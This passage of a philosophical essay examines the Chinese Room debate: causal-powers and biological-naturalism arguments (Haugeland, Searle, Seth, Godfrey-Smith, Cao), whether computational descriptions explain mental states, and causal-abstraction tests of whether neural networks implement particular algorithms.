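In his 1980 commentary, *Programs, Causal Powers, and Intentionality*, Haugeland argued that Searle could not appeal to causal powers without undermining the Chinese Room. He supposed that the right powers are those by which neurons stimulate one another with chemicals called neurotransmitters, and imagined a Chinese woman whose neurons have a thin coating that blocks these chemicals. A tiny, very fast demon who knows only English watches each neuron, works out which neurotransmitter it would have released, and massages the neighbouring neurons so that they respond as if they had received it. The woman therefore goes on speaking Chinese as before.

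Haugeland pointed out that the woman's neurons no longer have the power to stimulate one another. The demon has that power instead, and he does not understand Chinese. If a person's ignorance shows that running a program is not enough for understanding, the demon's ignorance should show that having the right causal powers is not enough either. One could tell the same story about any other powers Searle might name. Haugeland thought this unsurprising, because a program itself specifies causal powers, namely powers to change some tokens depending on which others are present.

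Searle answered that the woman's neurons still have the right powers and only need some help. If the demon reproduces the causes at a low enough level, he also reproduces their effects, including her understanding. Searle added that if someone had to massage his head to wake him each morning, this would not show that his brain lacked the capacity for consciousness.

That is a sensible claim about the woman, but it implies that an operator who knows no Chinese can do essential work in a system that understands it. Searle therefore cannot rely on the ignorance of the man in the room. He has to rely on the claim that moving characters around is the wrong kind of cause, which the thought experiment was supposed to establish.

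Searle's answer also makes neurotransmitters dispensable, since only their effects on the neurons matter. The demon could then take over the work of the sodium pumps, and then of other parts of the cell, reproducing their effects each time. If Searle accepts every step, hardly any of the brain's chemistry is essential. If he rejects one, he needs to explain why that part of the chemistry matters when the neurotransmitters did not.

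John Marshall, another commentator in 1980, asked how Searle could know that he had built a silicon mind unless he had an abstract description of what it shared with ours. Such a description would not mention carbon, but it need not be a program. For example, "produces 10,000 newtons of upward force" is an abstract description that mentions no material, and no program could guarantee that a machine satisfies it.

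### Whether experiments could decide

Searle called the question about silicon testable, but it is unclear what test he had in mind. Suppose a stroke destroys a part of a woman's brain that she needs to follow speech, and surgeons replace it with a silicon device. If she still cannot follow a conversation, the device has failed to do even what everyone agrees the tissue did. If she answers well, Searle cannot take her answers as proof that she understands.

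She might say that words make sense to her again, but Searle has a reason to distrust this report too. He thought that a patient with silicon in his brain might hear his own voice say things he did not think.

A better method would begin with healthy people, whose reports we have good reason to trust. Researchers could find out which brain processes accompany understanding, and then look for those processes in a machine. But in people the chemistry, the electrical activity and the causal organization always occur together. To find out which of them matters, we would have to change one and keep the others the same.

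Suppose researchers change some of people's brain chemistry. If this affects what those people say or do, the chemistry was contributing to the causal organization behind their behaviour, and a more detailed program could include its contribution. If it doesn't, nothing they report will show that they have lost anything. Such experiments could therefore show that a program needs more detail, but they could hardly show that no program would be enough. They give functionalists little more help because, as Harnad objects, a report of no change does not prove that nothing changed.

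### Being alive

The best-known recent version of biological naturalism concerns consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that we cannot simply assume that computation is sufficient for it. Part of his case is that brains have no clean division between software and hardware, because a neuron that fires alters its own connections and draws on the chemistry that keeps it alive. He also thinks that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and controlling its internal condition, and that this regulation extends down to the metabolism of single cells.

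Some headlines make Anil Seth's conclusion sound stronger than it is. For example, *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) presents an essay by Seth that won the 2025 Berggruen prize. But Seth's paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* concludes only that real artificial consciousness is unlikely along current trajectories, and that it becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical commentary, notes that Seth allows for a conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive".

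In Alex O'Connor's interview *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth argues that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. This is only a reason to write a longer program, which could include variables for a cell's energy supply that affect when the simulated cell fires. To conclude that no program is enough, Seth needs the stronger claim that metabolism must actually take place. A program cannot guarantee that, because metabolism consists in taking in and transforming real materials.

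Every being we are confident is conscious is alive, which is some evidence that consciousness requires metabolism. But these beings also evolved and are made largely of carbon and water, so the evidence does not single out metabolism. Metabolism is not sufficient for consciousness, since the brain keeps metabolizing in dreamless sleep. To test whether it is necessary in itself, one would have to reduce it without changing the signals between neurons and see whether experience faded. But if the signals stayed exactly the same, the person's reports would too, so they could not reveal any change in experience.

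Kleiner's reply to the article, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, calls the view indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness but objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. A thermostat is not alive but regulates its surroundings, and a candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it. Seth also draws on the free energy principle, a theory about how systems persist by keeping themselves within a limited range of states. A reader's comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* argues that anyone who accepts this principle should think language models *more* likely to be conscious. Whether or not that is right, the principle applies to so many systems that it is a weak basis for restricting consciousness to living ones.

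None of this bears on understanding Chinese unless understanding requires consciousness. But one could try to connect life with understanding more directly. A living thing has to find food and avoid injury, so some things are good or bad for it. Perhaps the word "hamburger" can mean something *to* a creature only if the creature has such needs. This has some appeal as an account of how meaning begins, but it cannot hold for each word separately, because a patient who has always been fed through a tube can understand talk about hamburgers. A robot that had to find electricity and repair itself might also have needs, and it is not clear why the relevant needs would have to be met by metabolism.

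### Brain rhythms

In his 2016 paper *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith also connects the origins of mind with metabolism and the way living cells work. Water constantly jostles the molecules inside a cell, and the cell gets things done by biasing this random motion, which the parts of an ordinary machine do not do. In his 2020 book *Metazoa*, he adds that neurons do more than pass signals to their neighbours. They also produce large-scale rhythms and electric fields that spread through the brain, and he suspects that these are part of what having an experience consists in. A computer that models the rhythms need not have them itself.

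How much of this a program could capture depends on why the rhythms matter. If they matter because they affect when neurons fire, the program can include those effects. Each simulated neuron would then respond to the combined activity of many others as well as to signals at its synapses. If the physical field itself matters, a program is not enough, and an engineer would have to build hardware that produced a similar field. The field would then be like the turnstile's steel arm, which the table of states doesn't specify.

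Godfrey-Smith's proposal is mainly about experience, but researchers could also test whether rhythms affect understanding. They could disturb a rhythm with a weak electric field while people follow a story. If comprehension suffered, that would be evidence that the rhythm helps to produce it. It would not show that the brain's own electric field is necessary, because a disturbance strong enough to affect comprehension would presumably also change which neurons fired and when. Evidence that the field itself is needed would require comprehension to change while the firing stayed the same, and it is difficult to see how such a change could affect what the person says.

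### What an artificial neuron would have to do

The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that biology matters, on grounds a functionalist can accept. In 1967 Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with different physical make-ups share some psychological states. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Cao argues that this was much less likely than it seemed, because a function limits what can perform it. Few materials can serve as a window, for example, though almost anything can serve as a paperweight. If neurons do enough different things that matter, perhaps only something very like a neuron could replace one.

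The gradual replacement in Pylyshyn's example seems easy if a neuron only adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a certain level. Cao emphasizes how much this leaves out. Real neurons respond to many chemical signals that do not simply excite or inhibit them, and they modify themselves as they work. Other kinds of brain cell also affect what neurons do. The table gives examples of what this would mean for an engineer building replacement neurons.

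| What a neuron does | What its replacement would need |
|---|---|
| Fires when its inputs pass a certain level | A simple circuit |
| Responds to hormones and other chemicals in the fluid around it | A sensor for each chemical |
| Releases nitric oxide, a gas that passes through the membranes of nearby cells | A way to make or store the gas |
| Grows new connections and loses old ones | Parts that can grow through living tissue |

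A device that did all of this would hardly be a chip in the ordinary sense. Cao argues that the functions of neurons are themselves hard to reproduce, so we should not assume that surgeons could swap neurons for chips without changing anything. Her argument does not require protein to have some mysterious power that silicon lacks. It weakens the arguments from gradual replacement, which begin by assuming that such a swap is possible. Chalmers could reply that the swap only needs to be possible in principle, but Cao's argument gives us less reason to believe that it is.

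It is weaker against a program that simulates a whole brain. A single artificial neuron has to release real nitric oxide because its neighbours are real cells. In a complete simulation the neighbours are simulated too, so a number representing the gas's concentration can affect the numbers representing their membranes. By Chalmers's definition, the simulation could share the brain's causal topology at this finer level of detail, subject to the earlier qualification about processors that update one part at a time.

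The detail might still be more than any computer could handle. Each of the brain's 10^11 or so neurons contains very roughly 10^10 protein molecules. A program that used one byte to track each molecule would need about 10^21 bytes, or a billion terabytes, just to store their current state. It would need far less if only average concentrations mattered. Nobody knows how much of the detail is relevant to understanding. Language models converse without simulating any of it, so conversation doesn't require it, but a critic can say that understanding does and that language models lack understanding.

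Unlike Searle's claim about silicon, Cao's claim is about functions, so experiments on behaviour can bear on it directly. Engineers could build devices that reproduce only the firing of lost neurons and see whether patients recover their ability to follow speech. If these devices worked as well as healthy tissue, including when patients had to learn new words, the extra chemistry would matter less than Cao supposes. If patients recovered only when engineers added chemical signals and the capacity to grow, she would be right that few things can do a neuron's job.

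## Whether computational descriptions explain mental states

Suppose surgeons restore a stroke patient's grasp of speech with devices that reproduce only the firing of her lost neurons. The devices run a program, and with their help she can follow a story again. Her recovery leaves open whether the program explains how she follows it. Perhaps the voltages in the devices explain everything, and the program is only a convenient summary of them.

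### Explaining a mind and being enough for one

Chalmers argues that the right computation is enough for a mind (computational sufficiency) and that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition and behaviour (computational explanation). He derives both theses from the same premises about causal organization, but they have had different critics. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computation could match certain human abilities. The psychologist James Gibson and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman argued that computation was the wrong framework for explaining cognition.

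One can accept that computations explain mental states without accepting that running the right program is enough to produce them. An autopilot's program explains why an aeroplane banked left, but running the same program on a desktop computer does not make anything fly. Similarly, someone might think that the brain's computations explain how we work out the grammar of a sentence, but that understanding the sentence also requires a living body or a history of contact with the world.

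One can also accept that running a program is sufficient for a mental state without accepting that the program explains it. Even if a program that tracked every protein in a Chinese speaker's brain produced a mind whenever it ran, a printout of the program would not explain why she understood one sentence and misheard the next. Similarly, if a law of nature connected a certain computation with toothache, we would know that the computation always comes with pain, but we would not know why it does.

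A computational explanation also requires more than a correct computational description. Chalmers grants that a stomach implements some computation. But his computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. Computation may also explain some mental states but not others. Schweizer thinks the looseness of implementation may rule out a computational explanation of conscious experience, but he defends computational accounts of propositional attitudes, such as the belief that snow is white.

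### "Syntax has no causal powers"

Searle attacked computational explanation in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He began with explanations he admired, such as the germ theory of disease and the account of photosynthesis. Each identifies a mechanism that causes the thing we want to explain. Cognitive scientists had promised explanations of the same kind, with programs as the mechanisms. Searle's argument that they could not deliver them comes to this:

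1. Something is a 0 or a 1 only because an observer interprets it that way.
2. What exists only in an observer's interpretation cannot cause anything in the system.
3. So the only causes in the system are the physical states that the observer interprets, such as voltages or the firing of neurons.
4. So describing the system as running a program adds nothing to a causal explanation of what it does.

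Searle acknowledged that computer users often give causal explanations that mention programs, such as that pressing a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi and not emacs. He answered that such explanations depend on the people who design and use the machine. He made an exception for a person who works through a program by hand, because she consciously follows the rules and this explains what she writes. He argued that neither kind of explanation applies to a brain, since it has no user and nobody inside it follows rules.

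His answer is unconvincing. If a cat walks across the keyboard while everyone is out, what appears on the screen still depends on which editor is running. The designers' intentions explain how the machine came to be set up that way, but the setup has its effects without them.

The first premise underlies Searle's claim that a wall can be interpreted as running a program. The premise is false if "0" and "1" are only labels for roles in a causal pattern. In that case, the proposed cause is a physical machine's being in a particular state, such as state B, rather than an observer's interpretation or the abstract machine table.

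### Whether physical causes leave anything to do

Searle had another reason, which does not depend on observers. He wrote that an implemented program has no causal powers beyond those of the medium that implements it. Jaegwon Kim developed a similar thought into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. If the voltages in the microcontroller turnstile are enough to make its lamp flash green, the turnstile's unlocked state seems to contribute nothing further to causing the flash. If that state were a separate cause, the flash would have two sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two gunmen shoot at the same moment. It would be strange if every output of every computer had two sufficient causes in this way.

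If the exclusion argument worked against programs, it would also work against much of biology. A moth survives because it is camouflaged, but its camouflage has no effect on birds beyond the effects of its pigments and scales. The argument would also work against Searle's theory of thirst. He held that thirst is a higher-level feature of the brain, realized in its neurons, and that it makes people drink. If the causal role of neurons rules out one for programs, it also rules out one for thirst. So Searle cannot use the argument against programs alone, and has to go back to his claim that computation, unlike thirst, exists only relative to an observer.

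Kim answered some of these cases by pointing out that a whole can have powers that none of its parts has. A heavy table, for example, can break a floorboard that no single molecule of it could. But being camouflaged or unlocked consists in having some property or other that plays a certain role. Kim thought that each instance of being camouflaged or unlocked has exactly the causal powers of whatever plays the role in that instance. On this view, the steel turnstile's being unlocked causes whatever its raised catch causes, because in this case being unlocked is nothing more than having the raised catch. This makes being unlocked a cause, but it gives no reason for an explanation to mention being unlocked when it could mention the catch.

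### What would have changed the outcome

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward defended an interventionist theory of causation, on which one variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must affect the second variable only through the first. In his view, we explain an outcome by identifying what would have made a difference to it.

Suppose the turnstile's catch clears the arm when raised at least 30 millimetres, and the catch was at 34 when a passenger went through. If we say that the arm turned because the catch was at 34 millimetres, we wrongly suggest that it would not have turned at 33. The better explanation is that the turnstile was unlocked, since the arm would not have turned if it had been locked. Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect in this way, neither too specific nor too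 general.

In 2009 Michael Baumgartner raised a technical objection to Woodward's definition, which required us to hold other relevant variables fixed while we intervene. We cannot lock the turnstile while holding the catch at 34 millimetres, so by that definition being unlocked causes nothing. Woodward later replied that we need not hold fixed the physical state that makes up the higher-level state. This seems right. No experiment could change one without the other, so our inability to do it is not evidence that being unlocked has no effect. The same requirement would also imply that the temperature of a gas causes nothing, since we cannot change it while leaving every molecule's motion as it was.

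The interventionist reply assumes that making a difference is all there is to causing. Someone might object that a cause must also produce its effect, and that only the catch does so.

### Making sure that something does the work

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accepted this stricter idea of a cause but still defended higher-level explanation in several papers around 1990, including *Program Explanation*. One of their examples is a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule caused the crack by striking the glass hard enough to break a bond, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would do so. The temperature is therefore relevant to the crack without producing it.

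Jackson and Pettit called this "program explanation" because a computer program relates to its results in the same way. The program ensures that a result will occur, while the machinery causes it. They therefore agreed with most of what Searle said about causes, but disagreed that a program explains nothing. If we knew only which molecule struck the flask, we would not know that the flask would have cracked without it. Similarly, if we knew only the voltages in one laptop, we would not know that a person with a coin would have given the same answer.

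Ned Block pointed out in 1990 that such explanations can be uninformative. If we define a sleeping pill as one that has some property that causes sleep, we learn little from being told that someone slept because he took a sleeping pill. Explanations that cite a program's states may seem to have the same problem. In the table for odd and even, state B is partly defined as the state in which an input of 0 produces an output of 1, so "it printed 1 because it was in state B" looks empty.

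Citing state B explains a little, because the state also has other connections. The machine enters it after an odd number of 1s, and would have printed 0 if the next digit had been a 1. A computational account of understanding can be informative in the same way. If understanding a story just means being able to answer questions about it, saying that someone understood the story does not explain her answers. We explain more if we identify the steps by which she got from the burned hamburger to the answer "no", and show which other answers depend on the same steps.

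### Mechanisms that have the function of computing

In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate vehicles, meaning physical states or signals, according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between vehicles that could also occur in other materials, a condition he calls medium independence. On his account, a stomach does not compute, because its function is to break down particular chemicals. A rock or a wall doesn't compute either, because manipulating vehicles is not its function.

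Piccinini and Chalmers disagree about whether a stomach implements a computation, but they agree that computation does not explain digestion. Piccinini thinks brains compute because what matters about the signals between neurons is largely their rate and timing, which other materials could reproduce. We explain how a brain does something by identifying its parts, what each part contributes and how they are organized. This kind of explanation is called mechanistic, and it is computational when the parts process medium-independent vehicles, which are signals or states that different materials could carry.

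In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argued that all functions depend on an observer's interests. On his view, we discover that the heart pumps blood, but pumping blood is its *function* only relative to our interest in survival. If so, a mechanism's function of computing would depend on an observer too. Piccinini answers that an organism's parts contribute to its survival whether or not anyone values that survival, and that a part's function is its regular contribution to goals of this kind. This is plausible for brains. But even if Searle were right about functions, the parts of the brain would still affect one another as they do. Functions help determine which systems count as computers and when they malfunction, but they are not additional causes.

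### Whether contents determine the computation

Oron Shagrir argued in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) that a system's organization may not determine which computation explains what it does. For example, the three-level gate computes AND or OR depending on how we group its voltages. Both descriptions are correct, but usually only one helps explain the gate's part in a larger system. In Shagrir's view, we choose between them by what the states represent. If both high and medium voltages represent smoke in a room, and the gate's function is to report smoke in either of two rooms, it computes OR.

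Piccinini would choose how to group the voltage levels without mentioning representation. Suppose the gate's output goes to a bell that rings at medium or high voltage. The bell responds to both levels in the same way, which is reason enough to group them together. This works for the fire alarm, but it will not settle every case, because different parts of a system might respond differently to the same signal.

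Frances Egan's *Computational Models* (2010) takes a third view, that computational theories specify a mathematical function and descriptions of what the states represent are a "gloss". Her main example is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which part of the visual system calculates where light intensity changes sharply across the image on the retina. These changes usually occur at the edges of objects, so we say the system detects edges. If someone connected the same mechanism to an ear, it would calculate the same function of sound but would have no edges to detect. We use the gloss to show how the calculation helps an animal see.

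This dispute matters to anyone who hopes computation will explain how thoughts come to be about things. If Shagrir is right, we sometimes need to know what a system's states are about before we can say which computation it performs, so it would be circular to use that computation to explain what the states are about. If Egan is right, there is no circularity, but the computational theory does not explain why the states are about edges. Either way, part of the explanation has to come from something other than computation, unless a large enough network of internal roles can determine what its states are about.

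### Testing a network for an algorithm

Brains are hard to experiment on, but researchers can record and change every internal state of an artificial neural network (a system of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections). So they can test whether the network follows a particular algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this work as the basis for an account of what it means for a system to implement a computation.

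They treat both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables, with a rule that determines each variable's value from the values of others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we can translate the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's so that the results always agree:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level system (the network), H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on L, ω translates that intervention into one on H, and τ translates the resulting state of L into a state of H. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change, applying it to the algorithm and running the algorithm.

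Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the subtotal. Give it 1 + 2 + 3 and it outputs 6. Give it 4 + 5 + 1 and it outputs 10. Now run 1 + 2 + 3 again, but partway through replace the state that we think holds the subtotal with the corresponding state from the other run. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. If we are right, we have replaced a subtotal of 3 with 9, so the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses about the copied state predict other outputs:

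| What the copied state holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The first number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| The final total | 10 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

An output of 12 could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The proportion of outputs that match the algorithm's predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

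The subtotal need not have a neuron to itself. Suppose that the network has two neurons between input and output. If S is the sum of the first two numbers and z is the third, the first neuron's activity is 3S + z and the second's is z − S. The output is half their total, which is always S + z:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 + 3 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 + 5 + 1 | 28 | −8 | 10 |
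| 1 + 2 + 3, with the first neuron copied from the other run | 28 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 + 2 + 3, with the second neuron copied from the other run | 12 | −8 | 2 |
| 1 + 2 + 3, with S changed to 9 and z left at 3 | 30 | −6 | 12 |

Copying either neuron alone gives the wrong answer. But S always equals a quarter of the difference between the two neurons, so we can change S without changing z by adjusting both neurons. Geiger and colleagues call this recoding a translation. They allow it before matching the network's parts to the algorithm's, so they do not require each variable to have its own region, whereas Chalmers suggested that requirement for his automata.

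This allowance seems necessary for trained networks. In a task that psychologists have given to children and animals, the subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs match or both are mismatched. An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, then checks whether the two results agree. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier experiments could not map this algorithm onto separate groups of neurons in a trained network, but could do so after a rotation, a simple linear recoding like the one for S and z.

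### Matching almost any algorithm

A linear recoding only adds and subtracts multiples of the neurons' activities. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any reversible recoding, including non-linear ones, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task.

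The proof relies mainly on two assumptions. First, different inputs never lead to the same internal state. Each state therefore identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover any intermediate value that any algorithm would have computed from that input. Second, for each possible output, every layer has some internal state that produces it. If activity levels can be any real numbers, uncountably many states produce each output, but the test allows only countably many interventions, so there are always enough unused states to give every intervention the result that the algorithm predicts. The theorem also assumes a countable set of inputs and a network large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

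The two-neuron network does not satisfy the first assumption, because it has the same internal state for 4 + 5 + 1 as for 5 + 4 + 1, so no map could recover the first number from that state. But larger networks often seem to preserve such information even when the task doesn't require it. Sutter and colleagues checked a small network on 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same internal state.

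They also tried to find such maps in practice, by training a second, reversible network to do the recoding. They tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The next word should be "Juana". The algorithm identifies the giver and then outputs the other person's name.

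| Network | Algorithm | Accuracy with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on the pairs task | Compare within each pair, then compare the results | Nearly 100% in every layer |
| The same kind of network before training | The same | Over 80% |
| Small network trained on the pairs task | Copy the first object, then work out the answer | About 50% |
| Pythia models before training | Note who is giving, then name the other person | 100% |

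The untrained Pythia models had random connections and could not do the task, which the theorem requires of a network. Yet a map could make their outputs match the algorithm perfectly. The map had probably learned which internal states would produce the right names, since it is hard to believe that the algorithm was already in the models.

Another experiment is even more telling, because the researchers knew which algorithm they should find. They had trained a network to evaluate "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" by working out the two bracketed parts and then combining them. Evaluating "Q and (P or R)" gives the same result through different intermediate steps. The researchers compared both algorithms with the network's second layer, which they had trained to hold the two bracketed results. With linear maps, the first algorithm matched almost perfectly and the second reached only about 75 per cent.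 With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

The failure in the third row of the table seems to come from a limit of the method used to find the map. With only 1,000 training examples, Sutter and colleagues found a map that scored over 99 per cent on those same examples. This was memorization, which shows that a high score can mean very little.

### Control and prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition. They argue that if we care about one task and one network, even a very complicated map gives us what an interventionist wants, because it tells us how to change the network to get any result the algorithm predicts. They regard this as implementation in a minimal sense, and add that a true claim of implementation may still explain very little.

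They describe a circuit that shows the difference, and an adding machine can illustrate the same point. One of its cells holds the sum of the first two numbers, but nothing reads this cell. Another adds all three numbers directly, and the machine prints the result. We would not ordinarily say that the machine gets its answer from a subtotal. Yet subtracting the unread cell from the other one gives the third number, so the two cells together encode the subtotal and the third number. To change the subtotal from 3 to 9 in the sum 1 + 2 + 3, we change the cells from 3 and 6 to 9 and 12. The machine then prints 12, which is also the result the algorithm gives by adding the third number to the new subtotal. The recoding is linear, so even a rule allowing only linear maps would not exclude this case.

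Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also help us predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child does well on the pairs task with shapes and faces. If she compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she can tell them apart but still fails, we were wrong about how general her method was. We can't use a map that we built to fit the shapes and faces to predict what she will do with arrows unless it reflects how she actually does the task.

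One of the experiments by Sutter and colleagues supports this. When they used one set of names to find the map and a different set to test it, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained version of the largest Pythia model. After training, they could match it perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. So the test distinguished a network that could do the task from one that could not, even with non-linear maps. This is the right kind of evidence, though it covers only one algorithm and one size of model.

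Geiger and colleagues are also somewhat reassured that the artificial maps are hard to find, saying that even a multi-layered reversible network could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but in most of the other cases the maps could be learned and fitted well. A map's failure to generalize to new names is a better reason to reject it than the difficulty of finding it.

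Allowing only linear maps would miss information that some networks store nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a pattern of activity encodes a symbol's identity, and the pattern's size encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. The researchers therefore leave open which maps to allow, and expect the answer to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks.

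Searle might take this as a concession that we decide which algorithm a network runs. We choose which maps to try and what to predict, but not whether a map that works for Juana and Kristi will also work for new people. If it does, the algorithm describes something about the network that we did not put there.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. A state that holds a subtotal in an addition could meet all three conditions. But to say that it represents a sum, they have to assume that the inputs and outputs already represent numbers, and they set aside how those came to represent anything. On their account, a computation can explain why an intermediate state has the content it has, given the contents of the inputs and outputs. It does not explain original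 intentionality, which Searle thought the Chinese Room lacked.
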